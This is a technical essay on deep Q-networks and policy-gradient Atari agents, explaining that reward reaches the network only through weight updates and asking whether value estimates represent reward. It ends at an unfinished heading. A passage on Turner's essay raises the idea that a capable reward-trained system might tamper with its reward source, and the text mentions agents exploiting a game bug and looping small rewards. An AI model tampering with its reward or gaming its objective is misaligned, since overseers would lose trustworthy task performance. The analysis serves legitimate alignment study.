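# Why Atari-era deep reinforcement learning agents had no representation of their own reward

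## How a program learns an Atari game from pixels and score changes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings send back a number called the reward that measures how well things went, and a training procedure changes the program so that it earns more reward in future. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable weights, makes the decisions. The method's first famous success was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which the London AI company DeepMind built to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a first version that learned seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reported a larger version that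 played 49 games at a level comparable to that of a professional games tester.

DQN's network became good at earning reward without ever receiving the reward as input. Reward drove all of its training, but the network chose moves using only a stack of four small grey images of the screen. Most Atari games display a running score, so the images may have held a clue to the reward, but they did not contain the number that the training procedure used.

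### One turn of the loop, in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of coloured bricks. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player scores between 1 and 7 points, with higher rows worth more, according to Pixelated Arcade. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists four possible actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left.

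A turn begins when the emulator, software that imitates the console, produces a screen image. DQN shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels, removes the colour, and stacks it with the previous three images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. This stack, called the observation, consists of 28,224 numbers, each the brightness of one pixel. A rule called the policy turns the observation into an action, such as "left". The emulator holds that action for four frames, about a fifteenth of a second of play, then returns a reward and a new image, which starts the next turn. The reward is the change in the game score, which is 0 on most turns and 7 when the ball has just knocked out a brick in the top row.

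Most good moves earn nothing at the moment the player makes them. A paddle movement that saves the ball pays off only when the ball reaches the wall again, and in some games the points arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned them. So DQN's training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counted for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

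Here r₀ is the reward that follows the present action, r₁ is the one after it, and so on. DQN used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a point 69 turns ahead, which is under five seconds of Breakout, counts about half as much as an immediate one. A point 100 turns ahead counts 0.37 times as much.

The case for discounting is more practical than principled. Researchers judge an Atari agent by its undiscounted score, but *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that agents tend to reach better undiscounted scores when they train on the discounted sum, which gives them no reason to put off scoring. DQN's training also departed from the score a human player would care about by setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to -1, so a 7-point brick counted for as much as a 1-point brick.

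Nobody can know the return in advance, so DQN's network estimates it. For each observation it outputs one number per action, four in Breakout, and each number is a value estimate, or Q-value: a prediction of the return that will follow if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. In symbols,

Q*(s, a) = the largest expected R over all policies, given situation s and action a.

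The network's outputs approximate this ideal. Once the estimates are good, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest estimate. During training, DQN made all its moves at random at first, and one in ten later on, to discover ways of playing that it would have missed by following its current estimates.

In one stretch of Breakout, Mnih and colleagues found that the program's value estimate was about 17 while it was clearing bricks at the lowest level. The estimate rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through to the top of the wall, and went above 23 once it had. With rewards capped at 1, the highest possible value is 100, the discounted sum of a reward of 1 on every turn forever. A ball behind the wall destroys many bricks as it bounces, without help from the paddle, and the program had learned, without being programmed to, to get the ball there by digging a tunnel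 at the side of the wall. The estimate rose to 21 before the extra bricks fell because training had adjusted the weights, using rewards that followed earlier play, until pictures of a nearly finished tunnel produced high numbers.

### What the Arcade Learning Environment supplies

DeepMind's researchers used an emulator interface described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). Hundreds of Atari games share this interface, so the same learning program can play any of them. The program sends one of at most 18 joystick actions and gets back a screen image, 210 pixels by 160, and a reward, typically the difference in score from one frame to the next.

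The environment returns the observation and the reward as separate items. The Farama Foundation's current documentation lists three choices of observation: the colour image a human player would see, a grey version of it, or the 128 bytes of the console's memory. None of these has the reward attached, so a researcher who wants the network to receive the reward has to add it to the input.

The environment became the standard test for reinforcement learning because the games suited the purpose and DQN did so well on them. Machado and colleagues argue that the games are varied, that people find them interesting and hard, and that an independent party designed them, so researchers could not have built them to favor their own methods. They count hundreds of papers that had used the environment by 2017. DQN's results probably contributed as much to its popularity because they were so surprising.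 Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a preface signed in 2020, that computer scientists who worked on games had widely thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful for them. The 2013 program beat all earlier methods on six of its seven games and a human expert on three. The 2015 program beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of the human tester's score on 29. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, on the equivalent of 38 days of play, but used the same design and settings for all of them. *OCAtari* (2023) calls Atari games the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms.

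DQN did badly at Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long plans before the player earns any points. Machado and colleagues also point out that in some games an agent can score best by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a person would take to be the goal. Later agents outplayed DQN long ago. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers DQN as part of the birth of the field and describes its improved successors in a later chapter. More than 100 of the games are still available for research, according to Hugging Face's *Atari Environment* documentation.

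### Other ways to learn from reward

DQN is a model-free method, which means it learns what to do directly from played turns without building a model of how the game works. A model-based method learns to predict the next screen and reward that would follow an action, such as moving the paddle left, and chooses actions by comparing possible futures. Sometimes the model doesn't have to be learned. Bellemare and colleagues also tested planning programs that used the emulator itself to look ahead. This difference affects whether an agent represents reward, because a planner needs some way to tell how much reward each possible future would bring. An agent that learns its own model therefore usually has a component that outputs predicted reward. DQN has no such component, and the closest thing it has is its value estimate, which combines many future rewards into one number.

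DQN is a value-based method: its network predicts the return from each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient methods instead train a network to output the probability of each action. In the simplest version, the program takes an action and compares the reward that followed with the average so far. Training makes the action more likely in similar situations if the reward was above average, and less likely if it was below. The network's raw outputs, which are converted into probabilities, don't measure a quantity such as return. Adding 1,000 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas adding 1,000 to all of DQN's outputs would make its predictions of return absurd. Many policy-gradient systems also train a value estimate to steady the learning, so the two families overlap. Both can run without reward in the network's input, because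 training uses reward to adjust the weights.

### Two things called "the agent"

Researchers use the word "agent" for two different things, which causes much of the confusion about whether these programs "know" their reward. One is the learner, the whole training system, which stores the images, actions and rewards of past play and uses them to adjust the network's weights. The other is the network itself, which only turns an observation into value estimates or action probabilities. In DQN, the network never receives rewards as input.

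The 2015 DQN paper uses "input" in two senses. In the abstract, Mnih and colleagues describe an agent "receiving only the pixels and the game score as inputs". In the methods, they write that "only the state representation is an input to the neural network", and the state representation is the stack of images. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the same program, describes it as "taking in only raw pixels as inputs". The post and the abstract are consistent because the abstract describes what the learner worked with, while the post describes what the network turned into actions.

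*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) contains the same ambiguity, although its learner and network are even more separate. It says that the inputs to an Atari agent include the pixels "as well as the reward signal", but its network has nearly the same structure as DQN's and takes the same stack of four grey images. The researchers trained the network with an evolution strategy, which works like selective breeding. In each round, their software made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's weights, let each copy play one game and sorted the copies by final score. In the main experiments, it then blended the best 50 into the starting point for the next round. The learning process therefore uses the score only once per game, in a sorting step outside the network, after the copy has made all its moves.

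Some of the networks bred in this way found a bug in one game that let them reach higher scores than anyone had reported before. These networks had no input for points and had survived because their ancestors scored well, though an onlooker might well call their behaviour greedy for points.

The learning algorithm no longer runs once training ends. To test DQN, Mnih and colleagues let each trained network play its game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, with the weights fixed. The emulator still produced rewards, which the researchers added up to get the scores they published. If someone had cut off the rewards during these tests, the network would still have chosen the same actions for the same images, because its computation didn't use the reward.

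This design bears on a dispute in AI safety over whether systems trained by reward come to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, opened the dispute in 2022 with the essay "Reward is not the optimization target". If such systems do pursue reward, a capable enough one might interfere with whatever produces the number instead of doing the task the number was meant to measure. Part of Turner's reasoning needed agents that begin training with no idea of reward, and DQN looks like a very clear example. How clear depends on what training leaves in the weights and what can be inferred from the pixels. The example covers only DQN and the feed-forward networks that followed its pattern, which base each decision on the current stack of images and have no memory of earlier turns. Some later Atari agents take the last reward as an input, so the puzzle does not arise for them in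 this form.

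## Where reward enters DQN's training and why its network never sees it

DQN's learner receives one reward per turn and uses it in a single addition. It then compares the sum with the network's current estimate and adjusts the weights based on the difference. Following one turn of Breakout from the screen image to the weight change shows that reward affects the choice of a move only through this adjustment.

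### From the screen to a move

The emulator's image has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers in total. The 2013 version of DQN converted the image to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84, and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area. Mnih and colleagues cropped it only because their image-processing code expected square inputs, but the crop also affected how much of the displayed score stayed in view.

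The stack of four such squares then passes through two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and each filter produces a high number wherever the patch beneath it matches its pattern. The first layer has 16 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, that move 4 pixels at a time. Each filter covers all four images at once, so it can respond to movement as well as shape. The second layer applies 32 smaller filters to the first layer's 6,400 outputs and produces 2,592 numbers. A layer of 256 units combines these, and the output layer turns the 256 results into one value estimate per action. For Breakout, which has four actions, the network has about 677,000 weights. The 2015 version was larger, with a third convolutional layer and about 1.7 million weights.

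Some earlier programs fed a candidate action into the network along with the images and ran the network once for every action they wanted to compare. Mnih and colleagues gave each action its own output instead, so a single run evaluates all of them. The program then takes the action with the largest output:

chosen action = the a for which Q(s, a; θ) is largest.

Here s is the stack of images and θ stands for all the weights. Apart from the occasional random move, DQN's choice of action depends only on these two. A reward can therefore change how DQN plays only by changing the images or the weights. The reward signal is not part of the images, so it can affect play only through the weights.

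### What the learner does with a reward

After each move, the learner stored the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation as one record in its replay memory, which held the most recent million frames of play in the 2013 version. It then drew 32 records from this memory at random and adjusted the network's weights to fit them.

DQN trains on records drawn at random because successive moments of a game look alike, and a network that trains on them in order can get stuck in a feedback loop. If its estimates favour moving left, most new records come from the left side of the screen, and training on those can strengthen the bias. Mixing old and new records weakens this loop and lets the network use each record many times.

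The learner runs the network on the observation in a record and gets four estimates. The recorded action determines which estimate to correct. The learner also runs a network on the next observation to estimate how good the new situation is. It adds the reward to that result after the network has finished computing, so the reward is not an input to either run.

The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, puts these pieces together:

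L(θ) = ( **r** + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

The reward appears once, as the bold r. The next observation is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The first two terms add up to the target, which the estimate Q(s, a; θ) should match, because the return from a move equals its immediate reward plus the discounted return that follows. If the move ends the game, the target is the reward alone.

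The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network, an older copy of the main network that the 2015 version used to compute targets. The 2013 algorithm had no such copy and used the network's current weights for both the estimate and the target, which is risky because each correction to the estimate also shifts the target. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) shows that under some conditions the gap between the two can then grow exponentially. Copying the weights to the target network only every few thousand updates keeps the targets fixed between copies. Wang and Ueda found that DQN can still diverge, although the 2013 team had reported no divergence in its experiments. The target network has the same inputs as the main network, so it doesn't receive the reward either.

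### A worked update

Suppose that the network's estimate for "left" is 2.0, that the program moves left, and that the ball knocks out a brick worth 7 points. The learner clips the 7 to 1. The best estimate for the next observation is 1.8. Then:

target = 1 + 0.99 × 1.8 = 2.782

error = 2.782 − 2.0 = 0.782

The estimate was too low, so the learner changes the weights to raise it. Wang and Ueda write the basic rule as follows, with α for the step size:

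change in weights = α × error × (how strongly each weight affects the estimate)

If the estimate rises by half a unit for every unit added to one weight, then with a step size of 0.01, that weight goes up by 0.01 × 0.782 × 0.5, or 0.00391. The learner makes a similar small change to every other weight that affected the estimate. In practice, DQN combined the corrections from all 32 records and used an optimizer that rescales the steps, but each record's error still scales its correction.

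The learner doesn't use the 0.782 again. When a similar picture comes up, the network multiplies pixel values by slightly different weights and produces an estimate a little above 2.0. Neither the 0.782 nor the reward of 1 is among its inputs.

The weight change doesn't show where the error came from, either. Suppose the same move had earned nothing but had led to a position with a best estimate of 2.81. The target would have been 0 + 0.99 × 2.81, which is again 2.782, and the learner would have made the same correction. Before reward affects the weights, the learner has already added it to a prediction of later rewards. The kind of knowledge about reward that the weights then hold depends on what a value estimate contains, which is a separate question from what the network receives.

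Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in this kind of learning a reward directly affects only the estimate for the action that led to it. If the paddle saved the ball 30 turns before the brick fell, the brick's reward first raises the estimate for the last turn before the hit. Later, when the learner draws the record of the turn before that one, the higher estimate raises that turn's target too, and so on back to the save. The paper also tested a faster variant that adds up several successive rewards before it uses an estimate, so that one reward directly corrects several earlier moves. In both variants, the rewards stay in the target.

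*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) writes DQN's loss slightly differently, using the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so that a few records with large errors don't dominate an update. The reward still enters the loss only once, as part of the error.

### What clipping and frame skipping discard

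Even the learner gets only a coarse version of the game's points, because reward clipping reduces every reward to 1, 0 or −1. The 2015 paper describes clipping as a cap at 1 and −1, which would leave a reward of 0.5 unchanged, whereas the 2013 rule would raise it to 1. The two rules agree in practice because Atari games score in whole points.

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards because scores differ widely in scale between games and they wanted one step size that worked for every game. Each rally in Pong is worth one point, so errors would be hundreds of times larger in a game that awards hundreds of points at a time. The researchers acknowledged that the program might play worse with clipping, since it could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

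In the worked update, an unclipped reward of 7 would have given a target of 8.782 and an error of 6.782, almost nine times the error with clipping. Clipping can also reverse a preference. Suppose an agent can hit either a 1-point brick now or a 7-point brick one turn later, with everything else equal. In game points, the first is worth 1 and the second 0.99 × 7, or 6.93. After clipping, the first is still worth 1 but the second is worth only 0.99, so an agent with accurate estimates would choose the 1-point brick. Clipping applied only during training. The scores DeepMind published were in real game points, which the agent had not been trained to maximize.

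Frame skipping, which holds each action for four frames, removes detail about timing. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so skipping frames let DQN play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. But the learner also receives only one reward for every four frames of play. A brick that falls in the first frame produces the same reward as one that falls in the last, a twentieth of a second later. The usual implementation adds up the rewards from the four frames and then clips the sum, so two 7-point bricks that fall within those frames produce a reward of 1.

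Frame skipping can also remove objects from the images. In Space Invaders the lasers blink, and with a skip of four they blinked in time with the frames that the network received, so they never appeared in its input. The network would then lose lives to shots that it had no image of. Mnih and colleagues noticed this and used a skip of three for that game, the only setting they changed between games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a later standard procedure that first merges each frame with the one before it, keeping the brighter value of each pixel, so that objects drawn on alternate frames don't vanish.

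### Cutting off the reward after training

A trained DQN with frozen weights chooses moves without using the reward signal, so disconnecting it should leave the game unchanged. One could test this by playing the same game twice with the same sequence of random numbers and disconnecting the reward signal in one run.

The two games will be identical. The first images and the weights are the same, so the network produces the same estimates and the program picks the same move. The emulator then draws the same next image, and this repeats on every turn. The random numbers have to match because researchers usually keep some random moves in their tests; the 2013 evaluation made 5% of moves at random. The result follows from what the network computes with, so nobody needs to run the experiment. Reversing the reward, so that each brick subtracted a point, wouldn't change the play either. In all these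 cases the emulator would still draw the score on the screen, so the test removes the reward signal but leaves any clues in the pixels.

During training the result would be different. If the learner had treated a missing reward as 0 in the worked update, the target would have been 1.782 and the error −0.218, so it would have lowered its estimate for a good move. With no rewards at all, the only estimates consistent with the loss are zeros, because each one has to equal 0.99 times the best estimate that follows. The changes in the weights would gradually shrink the differences between the estimates for good and bad moves, and play would eventually deteriorate.

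Fujimoto and colleagues separated reward even further from the network that learns from it. They trained a DQN agent for 10 million steps, used it to collect 10 million records, and then trained new networks on those records alone. The new networks learned entirely from rewards that a different network's moves had earned. The training calculation needs rewards in the records, but it is the same whichever network earned them.

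The results also show that a network loses a way to correct its errors when fresh rewards stop arriving. Several standard methods, including DQN, played worse than the agent that had collected the data. The network's estimates could be badly wrong for actions that were rare or absent in the records, and the learner used those estimates in its targets. A method that Fujimoto and colleagues adapted to avoid such actions did much better and roughly matched the collecting agent with its random moves removed. In ordinary training, an inflated estimate tends to correct itself because the program tries the action, the reward is lower than predicted, and the learner lowers the estimate. A frozen network's estimates no longer change, so if one is too high, the program will keep making that move whenever the same images come up, however little it earns.

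### The same arrangement in policy-gradient agents

Policy-gradient methods have no target of DQN's kind, but they keep reward outside the network in much the same way. The simplest is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. After a program has taken action aₜ in situation sₜ, the method moves the weights in the direction

∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · (Rₜ − b)

In this formula, π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The first factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and it depends only on the observation, the action and the current weights. Rₜ is the return that followed, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the expected return from that situation. Reward enters through Rₜ, so it sets the size and sign of the step.

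Suppose the network gives each of Breakout's four actions a probability of 0.25, the program moves left, and the return is 3 against a baseline of 2, so the multiplier is 1. The update raises the raw output for "left" by an amount proportional to 0.75 and lowers each of the others by an amount proportional to 0.25. If the return were 1, the multiplier would be −1 and all four changes would reverse. The next time the network runs, it has new weights, but its input is only images and doesn't include the return or the multiplier.

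The 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues introduced A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, which replaced DQN's replay memory with several copies of the game running at once. One part of the system, the actor, outputs action probabilities. The critic outputs V(s), an estimate of the return from situation s. The multiplier in A3C is an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the critic had predicted:

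A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

A3C's advantage formula starts with the rewards from k turns. When k is 1, it becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as DQN's error. The learner holds the rewards from a few turns only until it has computed the advantages and updated the weights, so A3C keeps no lasting store of past rewards.

The word "critic", like "agent", can mean either a network or the larger procedure that uses it, so descriptions of the critic can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Boosted by External Knowledge* (2017) correctly states that "the actor does not have access to the reward", but adds that the critic takes the state and the reward as input. That is true if "critic" means the whole procedure for scoring actions. In the A3C paper, however, the critic's network computes V from the state alone, and it usually shares every layer except the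 last with the actor. The learner uses the rewards afterwards, to calculate the advantage.

Mnih and colleagues trained two kinds of A3C agent on 57 Atari games. The feed-forward one used the same architecture as DQN and, like DQN, chose moves from the current stack of images. After four days of training on ordinary processors, its mean score was 497% of the human level and its median was 117%, compared with 122% and 48% for DQN. It achieved this improvement without receiving reward as an input. The other agent was not purely feed-forward, because it had a recurrent layer that carried information from one step to the next.

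Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, came from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and adds a limit on how far one round of training can change the policy. Its objective is the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, and ε sets the limit. With ε at 0.2, an action that turned out well gains nothing further in the objective once its probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.30. Reward is again inside A, the estimated advantage.

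Papers normally write PPO's probability ratio as rₜ, the symbol that other papers use for reward. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) does so in its description of PPO. PPO's clipping limits the change in an action's probability and is unrelated to reward clipping, but a reader could easily mistake the clipped rₜ in its formula for a clipped reward.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the version that multiplies by an advantage as one of the most commonly used forms of policy gradient. The evolution strategies tried on Atari are closely related to policy gradients. Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that one of them, developed at OpenAI, follows the same formula as REINFORCE, except that the program adds noise to the weights instead of to the moves, then multiplies that noise by the resulting score for the whole game.

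None of these formulas prevents a designer from feeding reward to the network. REINFORCE and PPO are rules for changing weights, and they work with any input the designer chooses. A PPO agent's network, like DQN's, doesn't receive reward if the designer makes it feed-forward and gives it only images.

### Why designers could leave reward out

Keeping reward out of the network's input follows from the mathematical framework Mnih and colleagues used, though they don't argue for the choice. In that framework, the Markov decision process, the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. If a Breakout player knows where the ball, paddle and remaining bricks are and which way the ball is moving, the best paddle movement is the same whether the last brick earned 7 points, earned 1 or fell ten seconds ago. No future move can change rewards already earned, so knowing the last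 reward wouldn't help a network that has the full situation choose an action.

This argument requires the observation to contain the full situation, but an Atari screen doesn't always show it. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that different states of the emulator can look identical on the screen, so they formally defined the situation as the entire history of images and actions. Even that full history left out the rewards. Then, because this type of network needs a fixed-size input, they cut the history down to the last four images and dropped the past actions as well.

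For most Atari games the shortcut worked, probably because the facts that matter are usually on the screen. The A3C results give a rough idea of how much was missing, since adding a memory of earlier turns raised the average score from 497% to 623% of the human level but lowered the median from 117% to 113%. Memory seems to have helped a great deal in some games and very little in a typical one. This comparison is evidence about the value of older images, but it gives little evidence of what a reward input would have added.

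A network needs reward as an input when past rewards reveal something that the images don't. Suppose a game has two identical levers. At the start of each game, the computer picks one at random to give 1 point per pull for the next 100 turns, while the other gives nothing. The screen never changes, so a feed-forward network that receives only the screen can't determine which lever gives points, and it will average 50 points however long it trains. A network that also receives the last action and the last reward can learn to repeat a pull that scored and switch after one that didn't. It scores on the first turn half the time and on every turn after that, for an average of 99.5 points.

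Similarly, if the scoring rule changed after training so that breaking a brick lost points, only the reward signal would change. The images would look the same as before, so a frozen DQN would go on breaking bricks.

Hidden information alone doesn't make a reward input necessary, though. Mnih and colleagues trained the recurrent version of A3C in Labyrinth, a 3D environment that generated a new random maze for each game. An apple was worth 1 point and a portal 10, and entering a portal moved the agent to a random place and put back the apples it had collected. The best strategy was to find the portal and keep returning to it. The network received only colour images, yet it learned a reasonable strategy and averaged about 50 points in a minute of play. It had to remember where things were in the current maze, but apples and portals had the same values in every maze, so training could build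 those values into the weights. If the values had swapped at random between mazes, the network would have needed some sign of the reward to find out which object to look for.

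## What counts as representing reward, and what a value estimate contains

Training built the values of apples and portals into the weights of the Labyrinth agent, so its network held some information about reward without ever receiving a reward. Whether it therefore "represented" reward depends on the meaning of the word, which can cover at least five things:

- Reward as an input: the reward signal is among the numbers that the network receives when it chooses an action.
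- A prediction of the next reward: some part of the network estimates the reward that an action will bring on this turn, separately from everything that follows.
- A prediction of the return: some part of the network estimates the discounted sum of all the rewards to come.
- A concept of the reward process: the network holds information that a reward signal exists, where it comes from and what it does to the agent (it changes the weights), in a form that can affect the choice of actions.
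- Reward as a goal: the agent chooses actions because they lead to reward, so if reward and the task came apart, it would go after the reward. Turner's "reward optimizer" is a strict version of this.

DQN's network has no reward input and no output for the next reward. But each of its outputs predicts the return, because training only pushes those outputs towards the return. The unqualified claim that DQN had no representation of reward is therefore too strong.

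### Whether a value estimate is a representation

A defender of the unqualified claim could reply that a value estimate represents nothing and is only a number that rises when certain images come in. Philosophers take this kind of objection seriously. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that machine-learning researchers use "representation" for a model's internal encodings in general. Philosophers usually require a state to play the right kind of role in the system, as well as to track some feature of the world.

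*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. It distinguishes the vehicle, the internal state that does the encoding, from the content, what that state stands for. In an agent that plays Breakout, one vehicle is the output unit for "left", and its content, if it has any, is the return from moving left.

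*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) lists four aspects of representation that different fields look for. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can use, and later stages may actually use it. A state can have some of these without the others. For example, the output of the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it much further before its format is usable.

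DQN's value estimates do well on all four. They carry information about the return, as the Breakout estimate did when it rose just before the ball broke through the wall. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded a DQN's value estimates and the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, then mapped the states so that those with similar hidden-layer activity were close together. One group of Breakout states came from an emulator bug that let the ball through a tunnel before the tunnel was complete. The network gave these states high values, like those for finished tunnels, so its estimates seem to have tracked what would happen next, and not just whether the picture showed a finished tunnel.

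The information in a value estimate is useful because the agent's task is to earn a high return. The estimates are easy to compare because each action has a single number, and the program takes the action with the largest one.

The program needs only the order of the estimates to choose a move. If someone added 1,000 to all four, a frozen network would play exactly the same game, so its moves don't depend on whether 2.782 is the right size for an estimate. The size did matter during training, because the learner compared each estimate with its target. Landau and Keren describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that internal states can acquire content through learning from feedback, provided they come to play a reliable role in successful behaviour. On that view, the size of a value estimate is plausibly part of its content, since feedback about rewards set it.

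A representation should also be capable of being wrong. Baker and colleagues note that a definition based on information alone leaves no room for misrepresentation, because a state that responds to both faces and electrical outlets carries information about both. Value estimates can be wrong. Zahavy and colleagues found that DQN gave wrong values to the first moments of a game, when blank frames replace the missing earlier images. These values are errors because they should have matched the return. Value estimates therefore count as representations of the return.

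The case for a representation of the next reward is weaker. When the ball in Breakout is just below a brick, the pixels are nearly enough to predict whether a point is coming, and some of that information probably reaches the hidden layers. A researcher could test this by training a simple decoder, a second program that predicts the next reward from 512 numbers in the network's internal activity. If the decoder worked, it would show that the information was present in a usable format, but not that the network used it to choose moves.

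### Getting a reward back out of the estimates

Someone with the right additional information can recover individual rewards from predictions of the return. In a deterministic game, where the same move in the same situation always has the same result, a perfect estimate equals the target that the learner would calculate for it. Rearranging the target gives

r = Q*(s, a) − γ · max Q*(s′, a′)

In the worked Breakout update, the target for "left" was 2.782 and the best estimate for the next observation was 1.8. If training had brought the estimate for "left" all the way up to its target, then

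r = 2.782 − 0.99 × 1.8 = 2.782 − 1.782 = 1

The subtraction recovers the clipped reward, not the brick's 7 points.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a version of this formula for environments with chance. It subtracts the average of the best next estimates, weighted by the probability of each possible next situation. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that someone who knows the Q-function and how likely each move is to lead to each next situation can work out the average reward of every move, but not how that reward is divided among the move's possible outcomes. For example, if a move leads to one of two screens with equal probability, a game that gives a point only on the first screen has the same Q-function as an otherwise identical game that gives it only on the second, because the move's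 average reward is 0.5 in both.

That ambiguity disappears when each move has only one possible outcome. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that rewards and optimal Q-functions match one to one in a simplified model of text generation, where adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text.

A policy contains less information about reward than a value estimate does. Doubling every reward in a game would double all the Q-values but leave the best moves unchanged. Skalse and colleagues show that many different reward functions share the same optimal policies. A network that outputs only action probabilities can therefore play as well as DQN even though its outputs contain less information about the rewards it was trained on.

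Recovering a reward from a real network would be less exact than the worked example suggests, because small percentage errors in large estimates can be large relative to a reward of 1. Estimates in Breakout were around 20. If the estimate for a move is 2% too high and the best estimate for the next observation is 2% too low, a true reward of 1 would be calculated as about 1.8.

DQN's network can't do the subtraction. It requires the best estimate for the next observation, which doesn't exist yet when the network evaluates a move, and DQN, as a model-free method, has no output that predicts it. One turn later, the network receives the new images and produces the 1.8, but it has not stored the 2.782. An outside observer who recorded both numbers could calculate the reward.

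The value estimates could in principle contain the missing prediction. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines when an analyst can work out how an environment behaves from an agent's Q-values. In a simple maze with one rewarded goal, the best value of a square is γᵈ, where d is its distance from the goal. With γ at 0.99, every square three steps away is worth 0.970. If there are two such squares, the Q-value of a move doesn't show which of them the move leads to.

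More varied rewards can remove these ties. Letcher and colleagues developed P-learning, a method that searches for the model of the environment that best fits an agent's Q-values. They applied it to an agent that had learned to move a simulated robot arm to any of four positions. The agent's Q-values were rough, but the extracted model predicted the arm's movements almost perfectly. They then trained a new policy entirely inside that model. In the original simulation, this policy could bring the arm to a chosen velocity, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

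However, P-learning needs the reward function as an input. An analyst with the Q-values can recover the rewards if they know where moves lead, and can often recover where moves lead if they know the rewards, but DQN's network outputs only the Q-values. Its hidden layers might contain some of the missing information, since Letcher and colleagues cite evidence that some model-free agents learn to implicitly predict what will follow their actions. Their own results don't settle whether this happens in Atari agents, because the results don't cover games in which the observation hides part of the situation, and the researchers had not tested the method on very large environments.

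Zahavy and colleagues claim that DQN learned an "internal model" of its games. Their evidence is that its hidden layer grouped screens by stage of play, such as digging the tunnel in Breakout or keeping the ball above the bricks. But they used recorded play to calculate the probabilities of moving between groups, so the result doesn't show that the network itself could predict the next screen.

### The emulator and the technician

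Even perfect value estimates leave out where the reward came from. Suppose two laboratories train DQN on Breakout, starting with the same weights and using the same random numbers. In the first, the emulator returns a reward of 1 whenever the ball breaks a brick. In the second, engineers have disabled that part of the emulator, and a technician watches the game and presses a key that sends the learner a reward of 1 each time a brick breaks. The technician is never late and never makes a mistake.

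The two training runs therefore never diverge. The two replay memories hold identical records of images, actions and rewards, and the two networks finish training with identical weights. Given the same screen, both networks produce the same value estimates, so the estimates can't encode whether the rewards came from software or from a person pressing a key.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about minds. As Landau and Keren explain it, a brain state that occurs when a person sees a dog also correlates with the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. In poor light, a horse may cause the same state. Correlation alone can't determine which of these the state is about. DQN's estimate for "left" likewise correlates with future broken bricks, future rewards and, in the second laboratory, future key presses.

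Some philosophers hold that a state's history helps determine its content. On such a theory, the second network's estimates might be about key presses, because key presses shaped them. Landau and Keren discuss a well-known challenge to such theories, Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, in which lightning accidentally produces an exact physical copy of a person. Swampman has the same internal organization as the person but none of the history, so it is unclear whether its states are about anything.

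The two Breakout networks are a milder case, since both have a history and only the source of their rewards differs. Even if that difference gave their estimates different contents, it would not affect how either network plays. It therefore can't give either network a concept of the reward process as defined above, which must be able to affect the choice of actions.

The technician could change the weights only by changing the training data. Suppose the technician misses every brick that breaks while the laboratory's lights are off, and the game shows a darker picture at those times. The second network would then learn lower estimates for dark screens, which is still only a relationship between pictures and returns. Nothing in its training would require information about a person, a key or a learning procedure. Such information would also be of little use to it, since none of Breakout's four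 actions affects the technician.

### The bonus box in Pacman

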